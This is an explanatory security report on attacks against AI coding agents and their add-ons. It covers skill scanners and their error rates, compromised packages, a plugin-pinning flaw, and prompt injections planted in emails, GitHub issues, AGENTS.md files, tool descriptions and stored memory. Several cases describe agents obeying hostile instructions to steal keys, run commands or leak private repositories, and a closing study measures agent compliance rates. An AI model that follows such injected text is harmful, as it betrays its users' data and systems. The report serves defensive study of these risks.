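Pattern matching searches a skill's files for suspicious content, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it, or the fingerprint of known malware. More elaborate versions follow data through the code to see whether a script reads a password and then sends it off the computer. The method is very fast, and the scanner built on it in *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) checks 142 skills a second.

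Pattern matching struggles to tell malicious programs from legitimate ones because both use the same commands. Code that deletes a folder looks the same whether or not the user wants it deleted. Pattern matching also has little to find when an attack is written in ordinary sentences. It raises false alarms too. Liu and colleagues saw Cisco's rules flag dummy keys in test files and a routine Python function whose name resembles that of a riskier one.

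In model-based review, a language model reads a skill's instructions and scripts together and judges whether the skill's actions fit its stated purpose. A request for a mailbox password makes sense in an email skill but not in a calculator. This method can catch harmful instructions written in plain language. Depending on which of five models it used, Wang and colleagues' scanner caught between 70% and 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged between 5% and 24% of harmless ones. The reviewing model is also exposed to prompt injection because it reads text the attacker wrote.

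Both methods cover only the package's contents on the day of the scan, so they cannot check anything a skill fetches later, such as the product list of the overseas-banking skill on ClawHub.

Sandboxed execution runs the skill in an isolated environment and records what it does. It produces the strongest evidence, because there is rarely an innocent explanation for sending a decoy key to a stranger's server. But it records only what happens during the test, so it can miss an attack that waits for a particular date, computer or second session. Some malware also does nothing harmful when it detects a test environment. Finally, sandboxing can only catch attacks that leave a visible sign of harm, and the overseas-banking skill would not have touched any decoy key.

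### How scanners perform in tests

Several 2026 papers measured how often scanners missed malicious skills and how often they flagged harmless ones. The largest test set, *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), has 3,944 malicious skills, 703 of them from real attacks. A language model generated another 3,214 to cover kinds of attack that are rare in practice, and the team kept only those that passed a sandbox check. For comparison, the team used 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which it assumed were harmless.

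Chen and colleagues tested SkillsMetric on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones, which they made mostly by inserting attacks into real harmless skills. Wang and colleagues tested their scanner, MalSkills, on the 100 distinct malicious skills from ClawHub and 100 popular harmless ones. Ou and colleagues built SkillLite, which uses a language model small enough to run on the user's own hardware. They tested it on several collections, including MalSkillBench and Liu and colleagues' 157 confirmed malicious skills.

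| Test set | Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | Sentry, with a language model | 1.6% | 23.4% |
| MalSkillBench | Cisco, with a language model | 7.3% | 36.6% |
| MalSkillBench | Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 13.4% | 15.5% |
| MalSkillBench | SkillLite | 13.2% | 5.1% |
| MalSkillBench | Snyk | 71.3% | 2.1% |
| MalSkillBench | VirusTotal | 78.4% | 0.1% |
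| SkillsMetric's 266 malicious and 2,000 harmless | SkillsMetric | 37.6% | About 5% |
| MalSkills' 100 malicious and 100 harmless | MalSkills | 8% | 5% |
| Liu and colleagues' 157 malicious, with 299 harmless | SkillLite | 26.3% | 4.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' 157 malicious, with 299 harmless | Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 12.7% | 16.7% |

No scanner in the table consistently keeps both missed attacks and false alarms low. Those that catch nearly all attacks also flag a large share of the legitimate add-ons people use, and the two with the fewest false alarms miss most attacks.

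Measured detection rates depend as much on the test set as on the scanner. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills in MalSkillBench but 87.9% of the 703 real ones. Most of the real ones used the same fake-prerequisite method as ClawHavoc, and 81% came from two accounts. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware, but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials in some other way. Its very low false-alarm rate is partly due to how the test was built, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

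Snyk's results show why outside testing is useful. Snyk reported that its critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 popular ones. But those malicious skills were in the set because Snyk's scanner had flagged them. When Guo and colleagues tested the scanner, it missed 23% of the real attacks and 71% of the full set.

Most scanners have more trouble detecting attacks made only of instructions. In MalSkillBench, AI-Infra-Guard caught 99% of code-based attacks but 75% of prompt-injection attacks, although Sentry's scanner caught nearly 98% of the latter. SkillsMetric, which uses no language model, caught 93% of its data-theft samples and 42% of its prompt injections. It missed all 11 skills that destroyed the user's files, because they used the same commands as ordinary clean-up scripts. Some of these groups are small,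 so their percentages are rough.

SkillLite had the best balance of errors in its own team's comparison, but its miss rate was twice as high on Liu and colleagues' set of real skills as on MalSkillBench. Another scanner, SkillWard, missed 39% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench and 93% in Liu and colleagues' set. SkillLite's team includes an author of each test set, so an independent test would be useful. A scanner's results also depend on the language model it uses. When Ou and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard on MalSkillBench with a different model from the one Guo and colleagues had used, it missed fewer attacks but flagged 23% of the harmless skills instead of 15.5%.

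### What ClawHub's own scanners report

ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal in February and has since added other scanners. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for 67,453 skills on 31 May. Its authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they are reporting on their own registry and, in part, their own scanner.

Each skill goes through three checks. VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus engines over its files, a pattern matcher looks for risky code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines what the instructions would have an agent do. A language model then gives a verdict based on the results and other information, such as where the skill came from. It rated 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious, so the share of bad skills in the registry that day was 0.3% or 38%, depending on which label one counts. Koc and colleagues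 warn against using either figure as an estimate of prevalence, because no person had checked the verdicts.

The three scanners rarely agree on which skills to flag. Of the skills flagged at all, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and all three flagged 0.69% of the whole collection. This is partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 14. SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the skills rated suspicious, but its findings often mean that a skill could do a lot of damage, which is also true of many useful skills.

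Wang and colleagues confirmed 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already scanned their listings, 230 of them on ClawHub.

### Why most alarms can be false

The probability that a flagged skill is malicious depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all skills that are malicious. Suppose a scanner detects 99% of malicious skills and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones, which is better than any result in the table of tests. If malicious skills are rare, a skill it flags is still less than 99% likely to be malicious.

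If 0.16% of skills are malicious, the rate Liu and colleagues report, a registry of 100,000 skills contains 160 malicious ones, and the scanner catches about 158 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,840 harmless skills, or about 998. Only 14% of the roughly 1,156 skills it flags are malicious.

| Share of skills that are malicious | Malicious skills caught, per 100,000 scanned | Harmless skills flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
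|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 158 | 998 | 14% |
| 1.9% | 1,881 | 981 | 66% |
| 11.9% | 11,781 | 881 | 93% |

If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is very small, even a small *f* produces more false alarms than there are malicious skills. With SkillLite's error rates on MalSkillBench and *p* = 0.16%, fewer than 3% of alarms would be correct.

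The formula needs accurate rates, and rates measured in a test may not hold for a registry. MalSkills wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless skills in its test. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms among the 150,108 skills that Wang and colleagues scanned. It raised 220 false alarms and found 400 confirmed cases, so 65% of its alarms were right. One possible reason for the lower false alarm rate is that the harmless skills in the test were popular ones, which may do more that looks risky than the average listing.

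A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example where 0.16% of skills are malicious, running another equally good and fully independent scanner on the flagged skills would raise the share of correct alarms from 14% to 94%. Real scanners are less independent, since all of them can flag the same harmless network-testing tool. Liu and colleagues' funnel shows a more realistic improvement. Of the skills that matched a pattern, 3.7% were malicious, compared with 21% of those that also misbehaved in the sandbox, and people still had to sort out the false alarms.

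The work of reviewing false alarms grows with the registry. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, the web version of Snyk's report, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues put the number of skills on skills.sh at more than a million. At that size, a 1% false-alarm rate would leave someone roughly 10,000 harmless skills to review. ClawHub avoids most of this work because it gives suspicious skills only a warning. If Larkfield's owner browsed the registry, she would see that warning on more than a third of the skills and have little reason to think any particular flagged skill was dangerous.

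## Trusted packages that turn malicious

Even if Larkfield's plugin was harmless when the owner installed it, and she read every line, the code on her computer can change later without her doing anything. A package that people already use is more useful to an attacker than a new one because its users already trust it.

### How a reviewed add-on changes

Sometimes an add-on's own maintainer makes it malicious. The maintainer may have turned dishonest, or may have planned the attack from the beginning and published harmless versions until enough people had installed them. In other cases, an outsider steals the credentials a project uses to publish releases and publishes a malicious version under the project's real name and account, so checking the publisher doesn't help.

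An outsider can also take over something the add-on relies on. Some registries store only a link to a repository, and if the owner abandons that address, someone else may be able to claim it. The add-on may also stay unchanged while one of its dependencies (the packages it needs to run) becomes malicious. Even a small tool server can have dozens of dependencies, most of which its user has never heard of.

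Automatic updates spread all of these changes. Many users set up tool servers to fetch the newest version from a package registry at each start, and code editors update their extensions in the background. Packages also tend to accept a range of versions of each dependency, so a fresh installation takes the newest one in the range. Automatic updates deliver security fixes that most people would never install by hand, but they also deliver malicious releases, usually without a new request for the user's approval.

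### The postmark-mcp email server

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to Postmark was offering a tool server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It let agents send email through Postmark. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. Postmark calls the developer an impersonator who built trust over 15 versions, and says it had never published a tool server on npm.

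Published accounts disagree about how long the package was harmless. BeyondMachines describes several months of legitimate use, while ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. The download figures fit the shorter period better. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports 1,500 downloads a week, and Paubox reports a total of 1,643 before the package disappeared from npm. Several months at that rate would have produced a much larger total.

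The malicious version was probably available for a little over a week. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, is dated 26 September. Koi, which discovered the hidden copying, assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads represented active users. On that assumption, it estimated that about 300 organisations used the server and that the attacker was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day.

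That assumption may be far too generous. The security firm Aikido found that a new npm package typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day from registry mirrors and security scanners, even if nobody wants it. If each of postmark-mcp's 16 versions attracted that many, automated downloads would account for 960 to 1,600 of the 1,643 downloads. The number of emails the attacker received is unknown.

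The damage to a real user could still be serious. A company's copied outgoing mail could include password-reset links, which an attacker could have used to get into its customers' accounts. Postmark told users to delete the package, search their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

### Stolen publishing access at Amazon Q, Nx and Cline

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent that runs as an extension for the VS Code editor. The extension had nearly a million installs in the summer of 2025. That July, an outsider used an access token from the project's build system, which had excessive permissions, to add malicious instructions to the extension's public source code. Amazon's normal release process included them in version 1.84.0, which was published on 17 July. The instructions told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

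Amazon withdrew the version about a week later. It said in its security bulletin that a syntax error had prevented the added code from running and that the incident affected no customer resources. It was mostly luck that prevented harm, since the attacker had got destructive instructions through a large supplier's own release process, and the extension came from the publisher that a careful user would have looked for.

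The following month, an attacker compromised Nx, a set of tools for building JavaScript software with millions of downloads a week. On 26 August the attacker exploited a flaw in the project's GitHub automation, obtained its npm publishing token and released several malicious versions, which stayed up for four to five hours. The malware collected passwords, keys and wallet files, and tried to use any coding agents it found on the computer, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, to search for valuable files. It then posted what it had found in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts.

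Some victims had not chosen to update anything. Nx's own editor extension fetched the latest release to check its version number, so opening the editor during those hours could trigger the attack. After npm removed the packages, attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. The cloud security firm Wiz counted 2,180 affected accounts and 7,200 exposed repositories. These counts measure harm better than downloads do, because each account or repository had visibly leaked something.

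On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool for Cline, an open-source coding agent, on npm. The only addition was a step that installed OpenClaw, which is legitimate software, on the user's computer. The release did not start OpenClaw's gateway or steal any data. Cline replaced the version after about eight hours, by which time it had roughly 4,000 downloads. The editor extension, which has many more users, was unaffected.

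Eight days earlier, the researcher Adnan Khan had publicly described how an outsider could reach Cline's publishing credentials through an AI agent that sorted incoming bug reports. Cline fixed that weakness quickly but said it had failed to properly cancel one of the exposed tokens. Whoever used that token could have published an infostealer instead.

### Poisoned dependencies in LiteLLM and Microsoft's agent-framework

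LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Other agent software often depends on it, and computers that run it tend to hold keys to several model providers. On 24 March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. The maintainers traced the theft of their publishing credentials to Trivy, a security scanner in their build process that the same group had already compromised.

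The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and secrets stored in program settings. In the second version, it ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program never called LiteLLM. An engineer at FutureSearch discovered the malware because a bug in it made the computer run out of memory. The engineer had not installed LiteLLM directly. A tool server in the Cursor editor depended on it and had fetched the newest version automatically.

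PyPI blocked the releases within hours, but FutureSearch later counted almost 47,000 downloads in a 46-minute window. Many of these were probably repeated builds and mirrors. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed a security incident linked to the LiteLLM attack and said it was one of thousands of affected companies.

In November 2026 attackers used a similar method on a library from a much larger supplier. Versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, were published on PyPI with a program that stole credentials. Kovacs (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, that this program also ran when Python started. It looked for credentials for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and for Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions, two systems that companies use to build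 and publish software. Credentials for the last two are especially useful to this kind of attacker because they may make it possible to poison another package.

An add-on can also choose a bad dependency for the user. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes a demonstration with Claude Code in which a plugin from an unofficial marketplace included a skill for managing Python libraries. When the developer asked for a common library, the skill directed the agent to a tampered copy that worked normally. The skill remained active in later sessions, so it could affect other installations. SentinelOne, which sells security products, does not present this as an attack on real users. The attack also requires the developer to install a hostile plugin first, and by then the attacker may have easier options.

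The malicious releases of Nx, Cline and LiteLLM were available for hours, so a user who always waited three days before installing a new version would have avoided all of them. The same delay would not have been enough for postmark-mcp or Amazon Q, whose malicious versions were available for about a week. Waiting also works only because other people install the new version first and one of them notices a problem.

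### Abandoned repositories and the SkillJacking count

ClawHub stores the skills it lists, but skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly link to repositories elsewhere, and those links go out of date quickly. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 skills in the registries' indexes that were no longer in the linked repositories. Most dead links are only a nuisance, but if a stranger can claim the old address, the registry then sends people to the stranger's files under the original listing.

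A trusted package can turn malicious after its developer renames a GitHub account and leaves the old name free for someone else to register, according to CraftedSignal (2026). Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories open to such a takeover. 121 listed skills depended on them, including one with more than 1,000 recorded installations. The researchers demonstrated the risk but did not report that criminals had exploited it.

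AIR gives much larger numbers for the same kind of problem, which it calls SkillJacking. In *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, AIR refers to its earlier work on the problem and puts the number of affected agents at 134,000. It describes the 925 skills involved as "hijacked", which could suggest a criminal attack, but it presents SkillJacking as one of a series of its own demonstrations. *Plugin4Shell* does not explain how AIR counted the agents.

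An average of about 145 agents per skill is plausible, but "affected" is ambiguous. If AIR added up installation counters, it may have counted some people several times, as skills.sh may have done with the Paperclip skills, and included others who had deleted the skills months earlier. A skill saved on a user's disk also stays the same until something updates it or it fetches material from outside. An attacker would control 134,000 agents only if each of them loaded the changed files and followed them. Without a counting method, 134,000 is best read as a possibly high estimate of how many installations were exposed.

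AIR's earlier experiment is a useful comparison because its skill sent data back. In June 2026 the company published a skill called brand-landingpage, promoted it in a marketplace and with an Instagram advertisement, and said that it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The skill only collected the user's email address, The Hacker News (2026) reports. Each address received would be evidence that an agent had followed an outsider's instruction, though one person may run several agents or the same agent several times. By September AIR was describing this as having "seized control" of more than 26,000 agents, but collecting email addresses does not show what else those agents would have done.

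The skill passed review because its file told the agent to get further instructions from a web address, and AIR changed the content there after the checks. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the traces the experiment left on GitHub, including the submission, the review and the skill file. But the total of 26,000 comes from AIR, which sells security products.

Web addresses in an add-on can also become malicious without any attack on the add-on itself. Programmers often put made-up addresses in examples, assuming that nobody will visit them. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the security firm Manifold found 349 skills that mentioned placeholder domains redirecting visitors to scams. This figure does not measure how many agents opened the addresses.

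Package names have the same weakness. Aikido found skills in 237 repositories that told agents to run an npm package called react-codeshift, which did not exist. A language model had apparently invented the name, and the repositories had copied it from a single source. An Aikido researcher registered the name before an attacker could. After the usual burst on the first day, downloads continued at one to four a day. Aikido attributes these to agents following the skills, which is likely because downloads of an unwanted package normally drop to zero. That is still very few downloads, given that 237 repositories contained the instruction.

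### What pinning promises

Pinning fixes an add-on to one exact reviewed version. For plugins from a Git repository, the registry records a commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint of one snapshot of the code. A reviewer reads that snapshot, and every user should then receive the same one, whatever the repository's owner does afterwards. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's documentation for its Copilot command-line tool described a pinned installation as immune to later changes in the repository.

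Pinning packages to specific versions would have stopped several of the attacks above. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would not have run 1.0.16. LiteLLM's maintainers reported that people who used their official container image were safe during the March attack because the image pinned every dependency.

Plugin4Shell is a flaw in how coding agents enforced such pins. AIR found it in May 2026 in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that the code it installed was that version. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. The missing safeguard was a check that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ, a repair that Constantin (2026) describes in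 *Plugin4Shell* as a single line.

The attacker needs control of the repository, for example through a stolen maintainer account, and the victim must use a plugin from it. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) explains that when automatic updates are on, the agent can install the substituted code without a click from the victim. An honest registry can't fully prevent this, because the missing check belongs in the agent. According to AIR, a registry could reduce the risk by accepting plugins from fewer code-hosting services, but that would not protect Gemini CLI.

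AIR told all four vendors in June and published its findings on 17 September. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages ten days later.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Status on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on 17 June | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | OpenAI listed the new check in its public changelog, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
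| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had announced no fix | No fixed version |
| Gemini CLI | Google told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the product and would not patch it | No fix planned; Google had moved consumer users to its Antigravity CLI in June |

Digital Matters found no CVE for the flaw and no security advisory from any of the four companies. That makes it harder for a business to find out that it has an affected version, because many automated inventory tools search for CVE numbers.

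AIR found Plugin4Shell through its own research, whereas the Nx and LiteLLM incidents were attacks in which criminals stole real credentials. AIR's statement that the flaw left "millions of agents vulnerable" seems to refer to the total use of four popular products. An attacker could reach only the users of plugins whose repositories the attacker controlled. AIR also calls the flaw the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with its own earlier work on SkillJacking. The company sells a plugin marketplace and says that customers who used it were not affected.

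The flaw still matters because Plugin4Shell affected organisations that had reviewed a plugin, recorded the exact snapshot they approved and relied on the agent to install it. Most of the people in this section's other cases accepted new code because they had not pinned a version. With Plugin4Shell, the registry entry would have shown the correct pin, so the substitution could be found only by comparing the approved snapshot with the files on disk.

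Even a pin that works covers only the files it names. AIR's June skill could have stayed pinned throughout the experiment, because the instructions that changed were on a web page. A pinned tool server can still fetch the newest version of an unpinned dependency, as the LiteLLM case showed. Pins also delay fixes, because somebody has to review each new version before moving to it. Anthropic's notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 listed nine changes, including fixes for dropped connections and scrolling, but did not mention the plugin check. A company relying on those notes would have had no reason to update quickly.

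## Hostile instructions in text the agent reads

Even if Larkfield's owner pinned her plugin and read every line of it, an attacker could still steal the cloud key, because her agent also reads text that nobody installed or reviewed. This includes customer emails, web pages, bug reports and the manuals of the software it works on. An outsider can put a prompt injection in any of these, and a scanner that checks add-ons won't examine them.

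The possible harm depends on who can write in each place and what the agent can do after reading it.

| Where the agent reads | Who can write there | What the agent could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Search the mailbox, write to contacts, reveal documents it can open |
| Web pages | The site's owner, people who post comments or reviews, anyone who breaks into the site | Repeat false claims, visit other addresses, act in accounts that the browser is logged in to |
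| Issues in a public code repository | Anyone with an account on the hosting service | Run commands in the build system, read its secrets, change code |
| Project instruction files | The project's contributors, or a website if the agent starts in the downloads folder | Run commands and change its own settings |
| Documentation | The software's supplier, and whoever owns the package names and web addresses it mentions | Install packages and run them |
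| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool server | Read local files and misuse other connected tools |
| Stored memory | The agent itself, after reading any of the above | Follow the same instruction in later sessions |

### Emails and web pages

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail, documents and chats. Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, and the employee did not need to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the company's documents and follow the instructions. Its answer could then send confidential material to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything.

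The researchers bypassed several of Microsoft's safeguards to get this result. Microsoft rated the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) critical and fixed it on its own servers before Aim published. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Copilot could only leak information in this attack, but Larkfield's agent reads the same kind of email and can also change code and restart services.

Web pages give attackers a larger audience but less control over who reads the text. A page can also look different to an agent than to a person. *The file nobody watches* (webhosting.today, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm SPLX in which a site gave AI crawlers invented content, and the AI systems repeated it as fact. A user who opened the page to check the answer would not have seen that content.

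### Issues in public code repositories

An issue is a bug report or request that a user posts on a project's page. Many projects run a coding agent on each new issue to label it or attempt a fix. The agent often runs inside the build system, which may also hold the credentials for publishing the software, so a stranger's text can reach an agent running in the same system as those credentials.

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security firm Novee demonstrated this problem in the public repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all running the vendors' default configurations. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that an outsider could start the attacks by opening a single issue. In Anthropic's repository, Claude Code ran the outsider's commands, which let them read files and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches and assigned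 the flaw CVE-2026-54316.

Novee could also steal credentials through Google's Gemini CLI, and might then have been able to tamper with released software. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and changed what the agent trusts when it runs without a person present. For OpenAI's Codex, the reported result was lasting control of the agent, because the outsider's instructions could get into a file that later stages of the same automated job also read. OpenAI separated those stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted, but other projects with similar workflows have to make that change themselves.

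In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) described another route at OpenAI in November. They started with the agent that labelled issues in the Codex repository and combined several weaknesses to work towards the release process for the Codex npm package. Their company, Depi, sells protection against supply-chain attacks.

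Someone has used this kind of weakness in a real attack. In February 2026, a stolen token was used to publish an unauthorised release of Cline. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, reports that the token was stolen through an injection in the title of a GitHub issue, which the project's issue-sorting agent treated as an instruction. The 4,000 in the post's title is the number of downloads, not machines.

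Private repositories can also be at risk when one token covers both public and private projects. In May 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs placed an issue containing hostile instructions in a public repository and asked an agent to review the open issues. The agent copied information from the user's private repositories into a proposed change that anyone could read. The GitHub tool server worked as designed, and the user's token permitted every step.

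### Instruction files in project folders

AGENTS.md is a text file that tells coding agents how to work on a project, for example how to run its tests. According to *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026), OpenAI introduced it for Codex, and Cursor, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and several others adopted it. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 has also read AGENTS.md when a folder has no CLAUDE.md (Cornelißen, 2026, *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*).

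Agents are supposed to follow instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which makes the files attractive to attackers. In early 2026 the security firm StepSecurity reported that an automated attacker had proposed a change to one open-source project's CLAUDE.md. The change contained instructions for the Claude agent that reviewed contributions. Claude recognised the attempt and refused to follow them.

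In October, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that its product had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file that looked like engineering notes but did not belong to any project. The file was in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. No malicious code ran, and Forever Security could not find out how the file had got there.

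A website could have put the file in the Downloads folder, because browsers let pages save files there and choose their names and contents. Operating systems normally ask for approval before running a program from the internet, but a text file does not trigger that check. An agent that starts in the folder then reads the file as instructions. Forever built a web page that demonstrated the whole sequence, but nobody knows whether the real attacker used one.

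Forever somewhat overstates the case in saying that the attack works without anyone clicking anything or making a mistake. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, cites tests by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a download notice, while Brave asked for approval. Someone must also start an agent in the folder where the file was saved. David reports that the package belonged to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows, whereas the planted file relied on a feature of macOS, so it is unclear how much damage the installation would have done.

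Forever's figures for how many people are exposed are also hard to interpret. It says about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but those customers are companies, so a company might count even if only one employee does this. The article's summary for managers makes a different claim, that employees use these assistants at all in half of companies. Cornelißen notes that nobody has independently checked the numbers.

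Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows an AGENTS.md file is working as intended. That is true of the file format, but a runtime could still apply different rules to a folder that websites can write to and a project the user has chosen to trust.

### Documentation written for agents

Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which gives language models a short guide to the site. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in 2024. Software companies use it to direct coding agents to their manuals. The format has no signatures or authentication, according to webhosting.today, so an agent cannot use it to verify who wrote the text.

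Many site owners may never have read their own llms.txt file. Common Crawl, which maintains a public archive of web pages, examined 584,107 of these files in *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) and found that about 68% came from templates. The website builder Wix alone had produced 41%. Common Crawl also cites a study by the marketing-software company Ahrefs in which 97% of such files received no requests. The risk is therefore probably concentrated in files that coding agents consult for technical documentation.

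Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli start-up tested that risk in August 2026 by scanning 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 of the sites, about 2%, a file written for agents mentioned a package or domain name that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible causes, including copying errors, abandoned packages and names that a language model had invented.

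The researchers registered a few of the package names and published packages that contacted their server when run. The first response from a Fortune 500 company arrived within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from large companies and start-ups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation. These included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes.

None of this required a hostile instruction. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, distinguishes it from prompt injection because a company can publish the documentation in good faith, and the danger arises later, when a stranger claims a name it mentions. Aikido's experiment with react-codeshift exploited the same weakness, but in this case companies' own documentation had directed agents to the unclaimed names.

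The responses are good evidence because they came from code that had run on companies' machines. They are not enough to calculate a compliance rate, since nobody knows how many agents read the files without installing anything.

### Tool descriptions

A user who connects a tool server usually sees a tool's name and perhaps a short summary, while the model receives the full description. Invariant Labs showed in April 2025 how an attacker could exploit this difference. The company connected Cursor to a server whose arithmetic tool had hidden instructions in its description. The agent read the user's SSH keys and the settings of other tool servers, then sent them to the malicious server during an apparently normal calculation.

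The hostile description can also affect how the agent uses tools from other suppliers, because the model reads all the descriptions together. In a second demonstration, Invariant used a malicious server to obtain messages through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp server. The attack didn't require a flaw in the WhatsApp server, because the agent already had permission to read and send messages through it.

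That malicious server showed a harmless description at first, then changed it after the user had approved the tool. Pinning the server's code would not help if the server ran on its supplier's computers, since the supplier could change the description at any time. Larkfield's owner would have to review the description each time it changed, but many products did not notify users of changes when Invariant published its findings.

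### Memory and settings that outlast a session

A language model does not remember earlier sessions, so the runtime saves notes, instruction files and settings and loads them when a new session starts. If an injection causes the agent to change one of these, the runtime will load the attacker's text in later sessions, even after the original email or web page is gone. The agent may also give that text more weight, because it now appears among the user's preferences or the project's rules.

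In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content, such as a web page, could lead ChatGPT's Mac application to save a false memory containing instructions. The application loaded that memory into new chats, where ChatGPT followed the instructions and sent the user's messages and its own replies to Rehberger's server. OpenAI blocked the route used to send out the data, but Rehberger reported that untrusted content could still create memories. Users could find and delete the false memory if they checked their saved memories.

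The AGENTS.md file that Forever found would have had a similar effect by directing the agent to register a new tool server in a Codex configuration file that applies to the whole computer. According to David, Codex would have loaded the server in later sessions in every folder, so deleting the original file would not have undone the change. At Larkfield, the altered setting would stay in place even if the owner deleted a hostile email and changed the agent's mailbox password.

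Companies have also tried to alter assistants' memories for marketing. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that some websites had AI summary buttons whose prompts included an instruction to remember the company as a reliable source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. It counted attempts rather than altered memories, so the number of affected users is unknown.

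### How often agents comply

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, tested how often agents would follow a hostile instruction in a skill. They took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library that defenders use to imitate known attacks. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as part of normal preparation for a task.

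The team then asked Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, to build a simple web application in a folder containing one of these files. Each agent could act without human approval for up to 120 seconds. Three other language models read the transcript and voted on whether the agent had complied. Each yes vote had to include a supporting quotation from the transcript.

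Gemini CLI complied in 95.5% to 96.1% of completed runs, and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%. The lower figure in each range comes from the judges' majority vote, and the higher one adds clear commitments that the judges missed. The results varied little with which model wrote the description, so an attacker would gain little from using an expensive one.

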